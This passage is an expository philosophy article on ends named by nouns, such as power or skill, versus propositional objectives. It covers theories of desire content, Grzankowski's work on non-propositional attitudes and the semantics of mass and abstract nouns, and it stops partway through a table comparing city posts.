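# Non-propositional ends and propositional objectives in practical reasoning

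## What an end is, and two ways of naming one

In the philosophy of action, an end is what someone acts for, whether for its own sake or as a means to something further. Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do in light of one's ends. People can name an end with a sentence or with a noun. For example, a candidate may knock on doors in April to win the election in May. The sentence "she wins the election in May" states that end in full, and it is either true or false once the votes are counted. She may also be seeking power. The noun "power" leaves open how much she seeks, over whom and for how long. She can have more or less of it, and there is no result like a vote count that settles whether she has it.

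Philosophers disagree about whether this is a difference in what people want or only in how they put it into words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories treat every desire as a desire for some conceivable state of affairs, which a sentence can describe. If those theories are right, "she wants power" is shorthand for a desire that a longer sentence would state in full. If they are wrong about some desires, then the usual accounts of wanting, and of how wants explain behaviour, fit the election example better than the power example.

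### Desires, propositions and states of affairs

Philosophers use "desire" broadly. Wanting water, craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as a goal are all "pro attitudes", or ways of being in favour of something. Philosophers disagree about whether these are fundamentally one state of mind or several. An intention is narrower than a desire. Someone lying in bed can want both to stay there and to get up, but once she intends to get up, she has settled the matter, at least for now.

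A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. "The earth moves" and "La terra si muove" express the same proposition, so Galileo and a modern English speaker can share a belief. A state of affairs is a way things are or could be, such as Ann's being mayor. The proposition that Ann is mayor is true exactly when that state of affairs obtains, and a state of affairs that obtains is a fact. An outcome is a state of affairs that an action brings about.

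The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out the usual way of connecting these notions with the mind. Beliefs, hopes, desires and the like are attitudes that people take to propositions, which are the contents of those attitudes. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it to be. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If a bus has left the stop, a man who believes it is still there has made a mistake and ought to change his mind, while a man who wants it to be there has only failed to get what he wanted, which is not a mistake.

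A desire's satisfaction condition is what has to be the case for the desire to be satisfied. Everyday reports of desire often leave it unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She might want to drink a cup or merely to possess one without drinking it, and she might want either of these soon or some day. The word "tea" does not specify which of these four states of affairs she wants. Her desire is presumably more specific. For example, if she wants to drink a cup soon, a packet in the cupboard will not satisfy her.

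### How a desire and a belief explain an action

On the standard picture of action, an agent does A because she desires that p, where p is some proposition, and believes that doing A would make p true.

Suppose Mr Xi gets up from the couch and walks to the fridge. When asked why, he says he is thirsty and there is a drink in the fridge. Here p is the proposition that Xi has a drink, and A is walking to the fridge. The explanation depends on p being both what he wants and what he believes his walk will achieve. If he wanted a drink but believed only that walking to the fridge would stretch his legs, the desire and the belief would not combine into a reason for going. The account also allows for cases where he has both the desire and the belief but stays on the couch. Unless something physically prevents him from going, he probably has a stronger competing desire.

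Many philosophers build this pattern into their account of what a desire is. On the version Michael Smith has defended, to desire that p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about that p. Others take the essence of desire to be a disposition to take pleasure when it seems that p, the belief that p is good, or the way a person's attention keeps returning to considerations in favour of p. Still others tie desire to the brain's reward system and the learning it drives. In their standard formulations, all these theories treat the object of a desire as a proposition.

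Whether the desire and the belief also cause the action is a separate question. Many philosophers once denied that reasons could be causes. Donald Davidson changed that with a 1963 article, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with making the causal view dominant again. His formula differs slightly from the one above, because it has a kind of action where the standard picture has a proposition. As the University of Notre Dame teaching notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* summarise it, a person's reason for doing something consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The difference matters little for Xi and his drink, but it matters to anyone who doubts that people pursue only outcomes.

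An intrinsic desire is for something at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is for something as a means. Xi's desire to reach the fridge is instrumental, because he wants to reach it only to get the drink. What philosophers call a realizer desire is for something that would count as one way of realising what one wants intrinsically, and it is easy to mistake for an instrumental desire. For example, a woman who wants to be civil and tolerant may want, tonight, not to shout at the drunk under her window. Keeping quiet would itself be civil behaviour, not a means to being civil later.

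### Propositional objectives and non-propositional ends

A propositional objective is an end that a that-clause can state in full, and someone achieves it exactly when the clause is true. Winning this election ("that she win this election") and passing that exam are both examples. In conversation, people usually say "I want to pass" rather than use the that-clause, but the end is still a propositional objective if "that I pass" leaves nothing out.

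A non-propositional end is an end named by a noun, such as power, skill, health or knowledge, that does not by itself settle what would have to be true for someone to have achieved the end. Being named by a noun is not enough to make an end non-propositional. "Victory" is a noun, but if a general is after victory in tomorrow's battle, the clause "that his army win tomorrow's battle" captures his end well enough. Without the battle and the date, the noun no longer settles what has to happen.

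The definition concerns how an end is named and leaves open what the person who has it is thinking. Perhaps everyone who pursues power has some clause in mind, or would produce one if pressed. An end is called "non-propositional" because it is named without a clause, and the label implies no theory of desire.

Ends of this sort have been prominent in ethics from the beginning. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* with the claim that every art and every action seems to aim at some good. His examples are health as the end of medicine, a ship as the end of shipbuilding, victory as the end of generalship, and wealth as the end of household management. A shipbuilder has finished when the ship is there, and it is easy to write down what has to be true at that point. For health or wealth, one can't do this without first specifying whose health, how good, or how much money. Victory can be either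 kind of end, depending on whether one is thinking of a single battle or of what generals are for. Aristotle divides the examples differently, into ends that are activities and ends that are works or products over and above the activity. He also ranks them, with bridle-making serving horsemanship and horsemanship serving generalship.

A modern list is longer and has a larger share of such nouns. In 1973 the American philosopher William Frankena catalogued things that people have held to be good for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) calls his list one of the most comprehensive. None of the items in its eighteen groups is a that-clause. Most are mass terms, which take "much" and not "many" (knowledge, power, freedom), or abstract nouns, which name a quality, condition or capacity (wisdom, health, strength, beauty). Many nouns are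 both. Some items are plurals, such as pleasures, virtues and true opinions. The entry closest to a state of affairs is the just distribution of goods and evils, which is also a noun phrase.

It is uncertain how much this shows. Frankena was listing what is valuable, which need not be what anyone pursues, although people plainly do pursue most of it. A list of goods for people in general also has to leave out particular elections and exams, so we would expect it to consist of nouns whichever theory of desire is correct. The two lists establish that people very often use nouns to name what they pursue and prize, but not why they do so.

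### A cellist, a politician and a parent

The first of three recurring examples is a cellist who pursues skill. She practises for four hours a day and has many propositional objectives along the way: that she get through the difficult shift in the second movement without a slide, and that she pass the audition in June. She keeps practising after the audition.

A politician pursues power. He wants to win the mayoral election because the mayor has power, and he would give up the election for a post that carried more. He may want power for itself or as a means to something else, such as lower rents, but in either case we name what he pursues with a noun, "power".

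A parent cares about a child. This example differs from the other two because the child is not something the parent is trying to get or have more of. Caring about someone is a lasting practical and emotional involvement with her, and it gives rise to ends, such as that her fever come down tonight or that she make friends at the new school. In all three examples, the most natural answer to "What is all this for?" is a noun (here "my daughter", which names a person), while the most natural answer to "What are you trying to do this afternoon?" can be stated in a clause.

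### Wording, content and value

Three questions about such people are easy to confuse: how their ends are worded, what the content of their attitudes is, and what has value.

The same attitude can be reported in different grammatical forms. In "I want a sloop", a noun phrase follows the verb. The logician W. V. Quine proposed that, when no particular boat is in question, we read this as "I want that I have a sloop", where a clause follows the verb. If he is right, the two sentences report the same desire, and the noun phrase doesn't indicate an unusual kind of wanting. Whether such a reading is also right for the desire for power is the hidden-clause question, and we can't answer it from the wording alone.

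In *Non-Propositional Attitudes*, Alex Grzankowski separates the object of an attitude from its content. The object is what the person loves, fears or hopes, and the content is whatever makes the attitude open to assessment as true, accurate or satisfied. On his test, an attitude is propositional if the truth of the proposition in question would make things as the person believes, hopes or desires them to be. Hoping that the meeting ends early passes. Loving a man called Bill does not, since there is no proposition whose truth would make the love accurate or satisfied, and it seems misplaced even to ask when it is satisfied. Even an attitude towards a proposition can fail the test. A mathematician's favourite proposition might be that two is prime, but its truth does not satisfy her liking for it in the way that an early finish satisfies the hope about the meeting.

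The test does not clearly put the three examples in the same group. It makes sense to ask whether the politician has got what he wanted, even if the answer is "to some extent", but much less sense to ask whether the parent's caring about her daughter has been satisfied. So wanting power and caring about a child may need different treatment, although a noun follows the verb in both.

The question of value is about the world, not about anyone's mind. Suppose that health is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value reports several views of what exactly is good. Panayot Butchvarov would say the property of being healthy. Roderick Chisholm would say the state of affairs of someone's being healthy, even if that state of affairs does not obtain. W. D. Ross would say the fact that someone is healthy, which exists only if someone is healthy. Others would add particular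 things and persons to the list. *A Distinction in Value* argues that a person or an object can have value for its own sake that does not reduce to the value of states involving it, and that any value such states have comes from the person or object.

A view about what has value is compatible with different views about the content of concerns and desires. Someone could hold that all the parent's concerns are concerns that something be true, and also that it is the child that has value. Someone else could hold that the politician simply wants power, rather than wanting that something be true, and also that only facts are good or bad.

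The main positions on content are propositionalism and objectualism. Propositionalists hold that all desires and similar attitudes have propositions as their contents, whatever the grammar of the sentences that report them. Objectualists hold that some attitudes have things or properties as their contents, and that this is not because they also have propositions as contents. (They use "content" more loosely than Grzankowski, who would say that such attitudes have an object but no content.) Decision theorists represent what a person wants by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that reflects her preferences. On this approach, wanting power means ranking outcomes partly by how much power one has in them. Some philosophers of action hold that actions and things, and not only outcomes, can be ends in their own right. In the parent's case, one view is that caring about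 a child consists in having many lasting concerns that this or that be true of her. The opposing view is that the parent has those concerns because she cares about the child.

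## Whether wanting power means wanting that one has power

On the hidden-clause analysis, "he wants power" is short for "he wants to have power". The unspoken subject of "to have power" is the politician himself, so the phrase expresses the proposition that he has power. If the analysis is right, he wants something to be true, just as he does when he wants to win the mayoral election. Propositionalism was long a working assumption in semantics and the philosophy of language and, according to Liefke (2023), became a topic of discussion only after 2000.

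### Where the unspoken "have" comes from

Quine's reason for adding "have" was a logical one. "I want a sloop" can mean that the speaker wants a particular boat, or that any sloop will do. Quine accepted Bertrand Russell's account of phrases like "a sloop", on which "a man sings" means that there is an x such that x is a man and x sings. *Non-Propositional Attitudes* sets out what follows for wanting. If the speaker has a particular boat in mind, the sentence becomes:

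∃x (x is a sloop & I want x)

Here "∃x" means "there is at least one x such that". If any sloop will do, there is no particular boat that the speaker wants, so the "there is" has to go inside the wanting:

I want (∃x (x is a sloop))

But this reports a desire that there be a sloop, which a sloop in someone else's harbour would satisfy. So Quine added the having:

I want (∃x (x is a sloop & I have x))

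The same reasoning applies to the politician. He wants to have power himself, rather than for there to be power, since the present mayor already has plenty.

The derivation assumes that we must translate English into this kind of logic to work out what a sentence means. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague showed how to do without that step. In his semantics "want" combines directly with the meaning of "a sloop", without a clause. Many semanticists have followed him, so the case for a hidden clause has to be based on how sentences with "want" behave.

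The best evidence for an unspoken "have" after "want" comes from expressions of time. In "she wants a car tomorrow", the wanting is going on now, and tomorrow is when she is to have the car. "Yesterday she wanted a car tomorrow" makes sense, but "yesterday she washed a car tomorrow" does not, because "tomorrow" can only date the washing. An unspoken "have" would explain the difference. Similarly, "he wanted power before he was forty" can mean either that he began wanting power before he was forty or that he wanted to be in power by that age.

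"Again" behaves the same way. Suppose a man inherits power, never gives it a thought, loses it, and then wants it for the first time. We can say that he wants power again, because "again" can apply to having power rather than to wanting it.

"Love", "like" and "fear" lack the extra readings. "He loved power before he was forty" can only mean that he loved it before that age, and "he loves power again" implies that he loved it once before. There is also no obvious word to fill in after these verbs. Loving a child is not the same as loving having a child, and someone may fear a dog without fearing that it will do one particular thing. Grzankowski, in *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional*, accepts that a hidden clause is plausible for "want" and "need" but argues that we lack reason to posit one for many other verbs.

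The evidence from "tomorrow" concerns English sentences with "want" and doesn't extend to every verb we use for ends. In "He is seeking power next year", "next year" most naturally tells us when he is seeking, not when he would have power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* still groups search verbs with desire verbs, because they share certain logical peculiarities. For example, if Lois Lane is seeking Superman, it doesn't follow that she is seeking Clark Kent. Friederike Moltmann and Mark Richard have each proposed that a state such as seeking has something like a satisfaction condition, namely the possible situations in which the search succeeds. If so, the politician's pursuit of power can have conditions of success even if the sentence reporting it contains no hidden clause.

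### Whether liking and fearing have a that-clause equivalent

The best-known arguments against propositionalism concern liking, loving and fearing. Michelle Montague (no connection with the semantics above) gave counterexamples to that-clause paraphrases in *Against Propositionalism* (2007), and Grzankowski acknowledges their influence. His own argument starts from the usual reasons for thinking that belief is a relation to a proposition. If John believes that grass is green, there is something he believes, and Mary can believe what John only hopes. Fear and liking support the same inferences. If Sally fears snakes and Sam likes them, then Sally fears what Sam likes. Reports of fear also help explain behaviour, since someone who fears snakes and thinks there are some in the pit will normally stay out of it. So unless we find a reason not to, we should take fearing to be a relation to the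 thing feared.

A propositionalist can accept all this and reply that "I want a sloop" also seems to report a relation to a boat. The question is then whether a suitable propositional paraphrase exists.

Grzankowski considers several propositional paraphrases of "Tom likes Sally". One is "Tom likes that Sally is nice", but Tom may be a masochist who likes Sally despite seeing her niceness as an obstacle. Another is that there is some property such that Tom likes that Sally has it. This is too broad, because Barack Obama liked that Osama bin Laden was dead but never liked bin Laden. A third is that Tom likes that Sally gives him pleasure in some way. However, people like dogs that mostly displease them by tearing up the house, and a client can like that a masseuse makes his back feel better without liking the masseuse.

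Grzankowski distinguishes the reason for an attitude from what the attitude consists in. Tom may like Sally because she is nice to him, but it doesn't follow that liking her is nothing more than liking that fact. Grzankowski thinks the reply that anyone who likes Sally must like something about her confuses the two.

The propositionalist's best paraphrase is probably a set of desires that Tom has for their own sake, such as that things go well for Sally and that he spend time with her. Grzankowski objects that someone could have all the attitudes on such a list and still not like the person. Jim believes that Jackie is kind, hopes she gets a good job and likes that she helps the needy, but he can't stand her. Similarly, Jones doesn't fear snakes, but bad therapy left him believing that they are scary, he wants to be far away from them because he thinks they tend to explode, and he fears that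 they will bite him because he doesn't want fang marks before a swimsuit competition.

Neither case defeats the improved paraphrase. Jim presumably doesn't want Jackie's company for its own sake, and his list leaves out that desire. Jones wants to keep away from snakes only as a means of avoiding explosions and fang marks. The propositionalist still has to provide a complete list, and there may be no list that works for everyone who likes someone, but these examples don't establish that.

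A different objection concerns the order of explanation. A woman who wants to be away from snakes can give a good explanation by saying "I fear them". Grzankowski argues that this explanation would be empty if her fear partly consisted in that desire, just as it is empty to say that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue". This objection is better but not decisive. "He's a smoker" can explain why a man wants a cigarette now, even if being a smoker partly consists in wanting cigarettes, because it places today's desire in a lasting pattern. "I fear them" might likewise place the woman's desire in a lasting pattern.

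Grzankowski also argues that every paraphrase gives liking the wrong object. If John likes Sally, the one he likes is Sally. If John likes that Sally is pretty, what he likes is that she is pretty, and it doesn't follow that he likes her. But the same pattern seems to hold for "want". If the politician wants power, what he wants is power, not that he has power. Grzankowski finds a hidden clause plausible for "want", so he needs a further reason to treat this pattern as evidence against a hidden clause for "like". The reason is that nobody has found the missing words for "like", whereas "what he wants is power" may also contain an unspoken "to have".

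The claim that fearing a thing is not fearing a proposition relies on the distinction between an attitude's object and its content. Grzankowski (2016), in *Attitudes Towards Objects*, gives the example of John, who fears that his party will be poorly attended. The proposition that it will be poorly attended is the content of John's fear, but he is not afraid of the proposition itself.

A propositionalist who wants to paraphrase "John fears bulls" has to supply a proposition, such as that a bull will hurt him. The best version is probably the conditional one, that a bull would hurt him if he went near it. This fits many people who fear bulls, but the same analysis doesn't fit someone who is terrified of house spiders and certain that they would do nothing to him.

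### Whether liking and fearing depend on propositional attitudes

Some propositionalists would give up paraphrase and say only that a person's likes and fears depend on her propositional attitudes. If so, two people with all the same propositional attitudes can't differ in what they like or fear. Grzankowski argues against this with a thought experiment based on a real experiment.

In 1977 S. M. Smith published a study of great kiskadees, birds that eat small reptiles and share their habitat with a venomous coral snake. Smith took six young birds from their covered nests soon after their eyes opened, raised them in captivity, and showed them wooden dowels painted with various rings and stripes. The birds gave intense alarm calls at dowels painted with the snake's pattern of red, yellow and black rings, but not at the others. They had never seen a snake, so their reaction seems innate.

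Grzankowski then imagines two populations of more sophisticated creatures, only one of which evolved alongside a deadly snake. A pair of twins from each population grows up in identical surroundings. All four twins say that snakes aren't dangerous and that they would like to see one. When one twin from each pair meets the snake, only the twin whose ancestors lived alongside it is terrified. The other two, Adam and Barry, have never met a snake. Grzankowski concludes that Adam, the terrified twin's brother, fears snakes too and that Barry does not. Yet Adam and Barry seem to believe and want all the same things.

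The propositionalist can reply that Adam has an additional desire, to be away from snakes, which he has never had occasion to show. Grzankowski thinks that only someone already committed to propositionalism would say this, and the reply is hard to reconcile with Adam's eagerness to see a snake. A better reply is that Adam doesn't yet fear snakes and is only disposed to become afraid when he sees one. Smith's experiment can't settle the matter. The birds gave their alarm calls when they saw the pattern, so the calls are equally good evidence of a standing fear and of a readiness to become afraid.

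### How far the arguments carry over to power and skill

The arguments about liking depend on cases where the report of an attitude and its paraphrase differ in truth value. Such cases are hard to find for wanting power. Jones can like that Sally is nice without liking Sally, but it is close to a contradiction to say that the politician wants to have power but doesn't want power. Even if he wants it only as a means of lowering rents, he still wants it. Someone can want power without wanting to have it himself if he wants it for his party, but then the clause only needs a different subject ("that his party have power").

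The same is true of the cellist. "She wants skill" and "she wants to be skilled" seem to report the same desire, and it makes sense to ask whether she has got what she wanted. So Grzankowski's arguments give us little reason to deny that wanting power or skill is wanting something to be true.

They apply more directly to other attitudes the politician and the cellist may have. A retired politician may still love power after he has stopped wanting any for himself, so his love can't simply be a desire to have it. The cellist may want skill because she loves music. If loving has no that-clause equivalent, a desire with propositional content can arise from an attitude that has none.

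### Reports that leave part of the desire out

The hidden clause may not capture everything the politician wants. Suppose he is a city councillor. Councillors have some power, so it is already true that he has power, yet he still wants power.

One explanation is that the councillor's desire for power is satisfied in one sense but not in another. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, distinguishes a desire whose content is true from a desire that has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends when someone has eaten enough. A person with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating now, so the content of the desire is true, but the desire continues. The councillor's desire might be like that. But he might also say that he hasn't yet got what he wants, which suggests that "that he has power" was never the full content of his desire.

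Fara (2013), in *Specifying Desires*, argues that a report of a desire can be true but less specific than the desire. Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow won't satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. *Underspecifying Desires* (2023) similarly claims that the truth of the clause after "wants" may be necessary but not sufficient for satisfying the desire. The councillor's desire, for example, can't be satisfied unless he has power, but some ways of having power wouldn't satisfy it.

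One could object that this relies on intuitions about whether people have got what they wanted, and philosophers disagree about those. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, therefore argue from what people are disposed to do. They argue against the "Satisfaction-is-Truth Principle", the principle that if someone wants p, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the possible situations where p is true.

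Their example is Millie, who wants to drink milk but believes that the only milk available is spoiled. If she had a desire that any drinking of milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk. But she isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk. So she has no such desire, although it is true that she wants to drink milk.

Each step is open to challenge. Perhaps Millie is speaking loosely when she says she wants to drink milk, like a woman who lives just outside Paris and says at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that the woman would have to take her statement back if pressed, but Millie wouldn't, because it is true both that she wants to drink milk and that she wants to drink fresh milk.

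Millie may be disposed to drink the spoiled milk but held back by a stronger desire not to be sick. The case of Trina is meant to rule out this kind of explanation. Trina wants a tree planted by tonight to hide her neighbour's plastic statue, but only bonsais are available. She has nothing against a bonsai, and someone else would do the digging, but she makes no effort to have one planted. No opposing desire explains her inaction.

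A critic might also say that people are disposed to do what will make them feel satisfied, rather than what will satisfy their desires. But someone who works to be remembered after his death knows he won't be there to feel anything when he succeeds.

Trina's case is a good model for the councillor's. Suppose he could apply for a post whose only power is to name new streets. He doesn't object to the post, but it doesn't appeal to him, so he doesn't apply. He wants power, and the post would give him some, but the post isn't what he wants.

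Grant and Phillips-Brown say that their argument doesn't depend on whether desires have propositional contents. If desires do have them, one way to repair the principle is to say that a person who wants p has a desire whose content is some more specific proposition that entails p. "That she drink fresh milk" is a plausible candidate for Millie, but the councillor's more specific proposition is much harder to identify, and he may not know it himself. The converse of the repaired principle also fails, because a person can want something more specific that entails p without wanting p. For example, a person who wants to die quickly need not want to die, and a man who wants his time in power to be short need not want to be in power.

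### Wanting the property of being powerful

David Lewis proposed in 1979 that the objects of belief, desire and similar attitudes are properties that a person takes herself to have or wants to have. On his view, a politician who wants power wants the property of being powerful, and he gets what he wants if he comes to have that property.

The proposal helps with desires about oneself. Suppose the politician has lost his memory and reads about a promising candidate, not realising that he is the man in the article. If he wants that candidate to have power, then in a sense he wants a proposition about himself to be true, but he doesn't want power. Lewis's account allows for this because it distinguishes wanting the candidate to be powerful from wanting to be powerful oneself. It also gives a simple explanation of how two rivals can want the same thing. Ann and Bob both want to be powerful, even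 though "that Ann has power" and "that Bob has power" are different propositions.

*Non-Propositional Attitudes* classes Lewis's view with propositional views for most purposes, although it may seem to support objectualism by making properties the objects of desire. The reason is that something still has to be so for the desire to be satisfied. Lewis wanted a single kind of object for all the attitudes, and he wanted to avoid saying that someone who expects a cat, but no particular cat, stands in a relation to a peculiar incomplete cat. His view changes the kind of content the politician's desire has, but the desire still sets a condition that he can meet or fail to meet.

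### Grzankowski's relational theory

Grzankowski also uses properties, but for attitudes that have no satisfaction conditions. In *A Relational Theory of Non-Propositional Attitudes* he argues that fearing Mary is a relation between the person who fears her and the property of being Mary. He uses the property instead of Mary herself because people can also fear Pegasus or love Sherlock Holmes, who don't exist and so can't be part of a relation. On his view, the property of being Pegasus exists even though nothing has it, and it identifies what the fear is about because only Pegasus could have it.

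The attitude's object, in this technical sense, has to help explain behaviour too. Suppose Tim and Tom both stay at home to avoid Bill, Tim because he fears Bill and Tom because he hates him. If Tim feared Sally instead, his fear wouldn't explain why he avoids Bill. The property of being Bill ties the attitude to the right person. Grzankowski suggests that people who like, love, fear or hate something tend to form desires about it, and that the desires depend on which of these attitudes they have and on what else they believe and want. (Neil Sinhababu doubts that attitudes without propositional contents can do this explanatory work.)

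An obvious objection is that Sally fears Mary, not a property. In *Attitudes Towards Objects*, Grzankowski took this objection seriously and preferred to say that the fearful person stands in a relation to a mental representation that works like a name rather than a sentence. He now thinks the objection is mistaken. On the standard theory, someone who wants Mary to sing stands in a relation to a proposition, but nobody concludes that she wants a proposition. She is in a state that plays the role of a desire, and the proposition specifies what that state represents. Likewise, Sally is in a state that plays the role of fear, and the property of being Mary specifies whom it represents.

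Grzankowski focuses on attitudes to named individuals, but he expects his theory to extend to kinds and attributes, as in liking cats or hating the colour blue. Lewis relates a politician who wants power to the property of being powerful, whereas Grzankowski would relate a politician who loves power to the property of being power, which only power itself has. The desire for power is satisfied if the politician becomes powerful in the relevant way. Love of power may well lead him to run for mayor, but nothing counts as satisfying it.

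## Mass terms, abstract nouns and ends that come in degrees

English grammar seems to reflect the difference between ends that come in amounts, such as power and skill, and objectives such as winning an election or passing an audition. "Power" and "skill" take "much", as "water" does, while "election" and "audition" take "many", as "cat" does. If this pattern were reliable, we could tell what kind of end someone has from the noun she uses for it.

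### Much and many

Linguists distinguish count nouns, like "cat", from mass nouns, like "water". Zamparelli lists the usual tests in *Countability Shifts and Abstract Nouns*. A singular mass noun goes with "much", "less" and "a bit of", and it can stand without an article, as in "she drank wine". A count noun goes with "each" and "one" in the singular and with "many" and numerals in the plural. If a mass noun has a plural, the plural changes the meaning, so "much wine" refers to the amount and "many wines" to the varieties.

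"Power", "knowledge" and "health" behave like mass nouns on these tests. "Skill" passes both sets, since we say "much skill" and also "three skills". Zamparelli calls such nouns elastic, and there are many of them. Katz and Zamparelli searched 2.7 billion words of English and measured how often each noun occurs with mass words and with count words. The correlation between the two rates was −0.028, so how often a noun is used as a mass noun barely predicts how often it is used as a count noun. Partly because so many nouns can be used both ways, some researchers think that noun phrases, not nouns, are mass or count.

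An elastic noun can name different ends in its count and mass uses. Someone who wants a skill might be content with learning to juggle, whereas a cellist who wants skill wants to play better than she does now. "Power" also has a count use, as when a city charter lists the mayor's powers. We can't tell how much power the mayor has by counting them, because the power to set the budget may matter more than twenty powers to issue licences.

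### Adding and dividing

Philosophers have tried to explain the grammar of mass nouns by their meaning. One proposal is that mass nouns refer cumulatively: if this is water and that is water, the two together are water. Another is that they refer distributively, so that any part of some water is also water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Mass Expressions*, neither property separates mass nouns from count nouns. Plurals also refer cumulatively, since horses and more horses are horses. Distributive reference has exceptions, because the oxygen in water isn't water, and the leg of a table isn't furniture although the table is.

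Power seems cumulative, in that a mayor's power over the parks and her power over the police are, together, also power. The same goes for knowledge of Greek and knowledge of chemistry, and for a cellist's skill with the bow and with her left hand. Health is less clearly cumulative. A man with a healthy heart and lungs may have failing kidneys, so the health of some of his organs doesn't add up to good health.

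Division gives mixed results as well. Half of the mayor's power is still power. Knowledge of chemistry divides into smaller pieces of knowledge, but the knowledge that Oslo is in Norway does not, so knowledge has smallest parts, as furniture does. Normal blood pressure is part of being healthy, but we wouldn't call it health.

Scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of parts here. Pelletier, in *Mass Terms*, thinks the formal theory of parts and wholes is completely out of place for abstract nouns such as "freedom" and "information". Zamparelli, on the other side, cites examples from David Nicolas, such as someone who can see only part of the beauty of Paris by day. Ordinary speech clearly allows for parts of beauty and of power. But amounts of knowledge don't add up as amounts of water do. A litre in the jug and a litre in the pan make two litres, but two people who each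 know the same ten theorems don't know twenty between them.

Some abstract nouns name things that vary in intensity instead of quantity. Zamparelli points out that adding water to water gives a larger amount of water, while adding chaos to chaos gives a higher degree of chaos. Lucia Tovena calls such nouns intensive, meaning that what they name can increase without taking up more space or time. One test is whether the noun sounds right after "a certain degree of", as "courage" and "intelligence" do but "chemistry" and "journalism" don't. Another is whether it can follow "most", as "research" can but "courage" can't.

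"Skill" and "health" look intensive by these tests, since "most health" is barely grammatical. "Power" seems to allow both readings, since we can say that someone has a high degree of power and also that most power in the city lies with the council. So a politician who gets more power may have gained control of more things, or firmer control of the same things.

### What the nouns name

Perhaps the simplest view is that "skill" names the property of being skilled, and that someone who pursues skill is trying to acquire that property. Friederike Moltmann objects that the noun and the longer phrase aren't interchangeable. Ordinariness may be boring even if the property of being ordinary interests a logician. Zamparelli suggests a possible reply, that a listener may look for a special point in the longer phrase just because it is longer.

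The pursuit of more of something is harder for the property view to explain. The cellist already has the property and is still pursuing skill, just as the councillor has some power and still wants power. A defender of the view could replace the single property with a series of properties, including that of being at least as skilled as the orchestra's principal cellist, and say that the cellist is trying to move up the series.

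Moltmann herself holds that these nouns stand for kinds whose members are particular instances of a property, which philosophers call tropes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is one trope for each exemplification of a property, so the cellist's skill is one trope and her teacher's is another, even if they play equally well. This fits sentences like "Julie's wisdom attracted Tom", where Julie's wisdom in particular attracted him. On this view the cellist is trying to make an instance of skill greater, or to create a greater one.

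Anyone who explains the pursuit of wisdom in terms of its instances has to add that the instance should be the pursuer's own. Zamparelli compares "John finally found wisdom" with "John finally found manifestations of wisdom". The second claim is weaker, since John could find manifestations of wisdom in his neighbour without becoming wise himself. The same mismatch arises with "water" and "portions of water", so it may not be a special problem for tropes.

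A third possibility is that the noun, at least in some uses, picks out a degree on a scale. "He needed a certain courage" means that he needed a certain degree of courage, not a certain kind. Nicolas studies nouns like "wisdom" and "generosity", which come from adjectives that take "very" and get their degrees from them. A very wise person, for example, has a lot of wisdom. On this view, the cellist is pursuing a higher degree of skill than she has. This best explains the word "more", but the degree alone doesn't fully describe what she wants, because her teacher has already reached it and she wants to reach it herself.

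The nature of degrees is disputed. Moltmann's *States versus Tropes* discusses Anderson and Morzycki's proposal that degrees are kinds of states. If they are right, a given degree of skill is the kind of state shared by everyone who plays at that level, and the degree view is close to the view that the noun stands for a kind with particular instances.

On all three views, the cellist succeeds only if she comes to have what "skill" refers to. Many philosophers think "she wants skill" contains an unspoken "to have", and this reading is therefore compatible with each view. We cannot determine from the semantics of "skill" whether her desire is for something to be true.

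### Three things "more" can measure

We can say that a politician wants more power, that he wants power more than his rival does, or that he is more likely to get it. The first is about how much of the end he wants, the second about how strongly he wants it, and the third about his chances. A retiring mayor may have a great deal of power and barely want it, while a student with none may want it badly and have no prospect of getting it.

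With a propositional objective, only the strength of the desire and the probability of success can vary. The proposition that a candidate wins the election in May is either true or false, so if she wants to win more than she did last year, her desire has become stronger. Winning by a larger margin is a different objective, and a 60 per cent chance of winning is not 60 per cent of a win. Power, unlike winning, comes in amounts, so someone who wants it can compare a post that would certainly give him a moderate amount with an even chance of a post that would give him twice as much. How he should choose between them is a question for utility theory.

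Strength of desire also has several dimensions. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) distinguishes how intensely a person feels a desire, how highly she values its object, how strongly it moves her to act, how long it lasts and how often it comes to mind. A desire can be strong in some of these ways and weak in others. Someone may think constantly about a war and long for it to end, yet feel no inclination to act, because she believes nothing she does would help.

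Burdman also describes how expectations can mislead us about the strength of a desire. In one experiment, smokers reported stronger cravings when they believed they would soon be able to smoke. Burdman argues that the expectation made their desire more pressing but not stronger. Similarly, a candidate who grows agitated in the last week of a campaign may want power no more than he did in the winter, and the office he seeks carries the same power as before.

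### When there is no single scale

Even for ordinary stuff, what counts as more depends on the noun. Barner and Snedeker (2005), in *Quantity judgments and individuation*, asked young children and adults to compare one large portion with three tiny ones. They judged the large portion to be more for "mustard" and "ketchup", but the three tiny ones to be more for "shoes" and "candles". The experiments also gave evidence that some mass nouns refer to individuals, so we can't tell from mass grammar alone whether to compare by size or by number.

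Comparing amounts of power may involve comparing several things at once. Suppose three posts in a city give their holders the following amounts of power over budgets and over appointments, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Post | Budgets | Appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 8 | 2 |
| Personnel director | 3 | 7 |
| Mayor | 9 | 7 |

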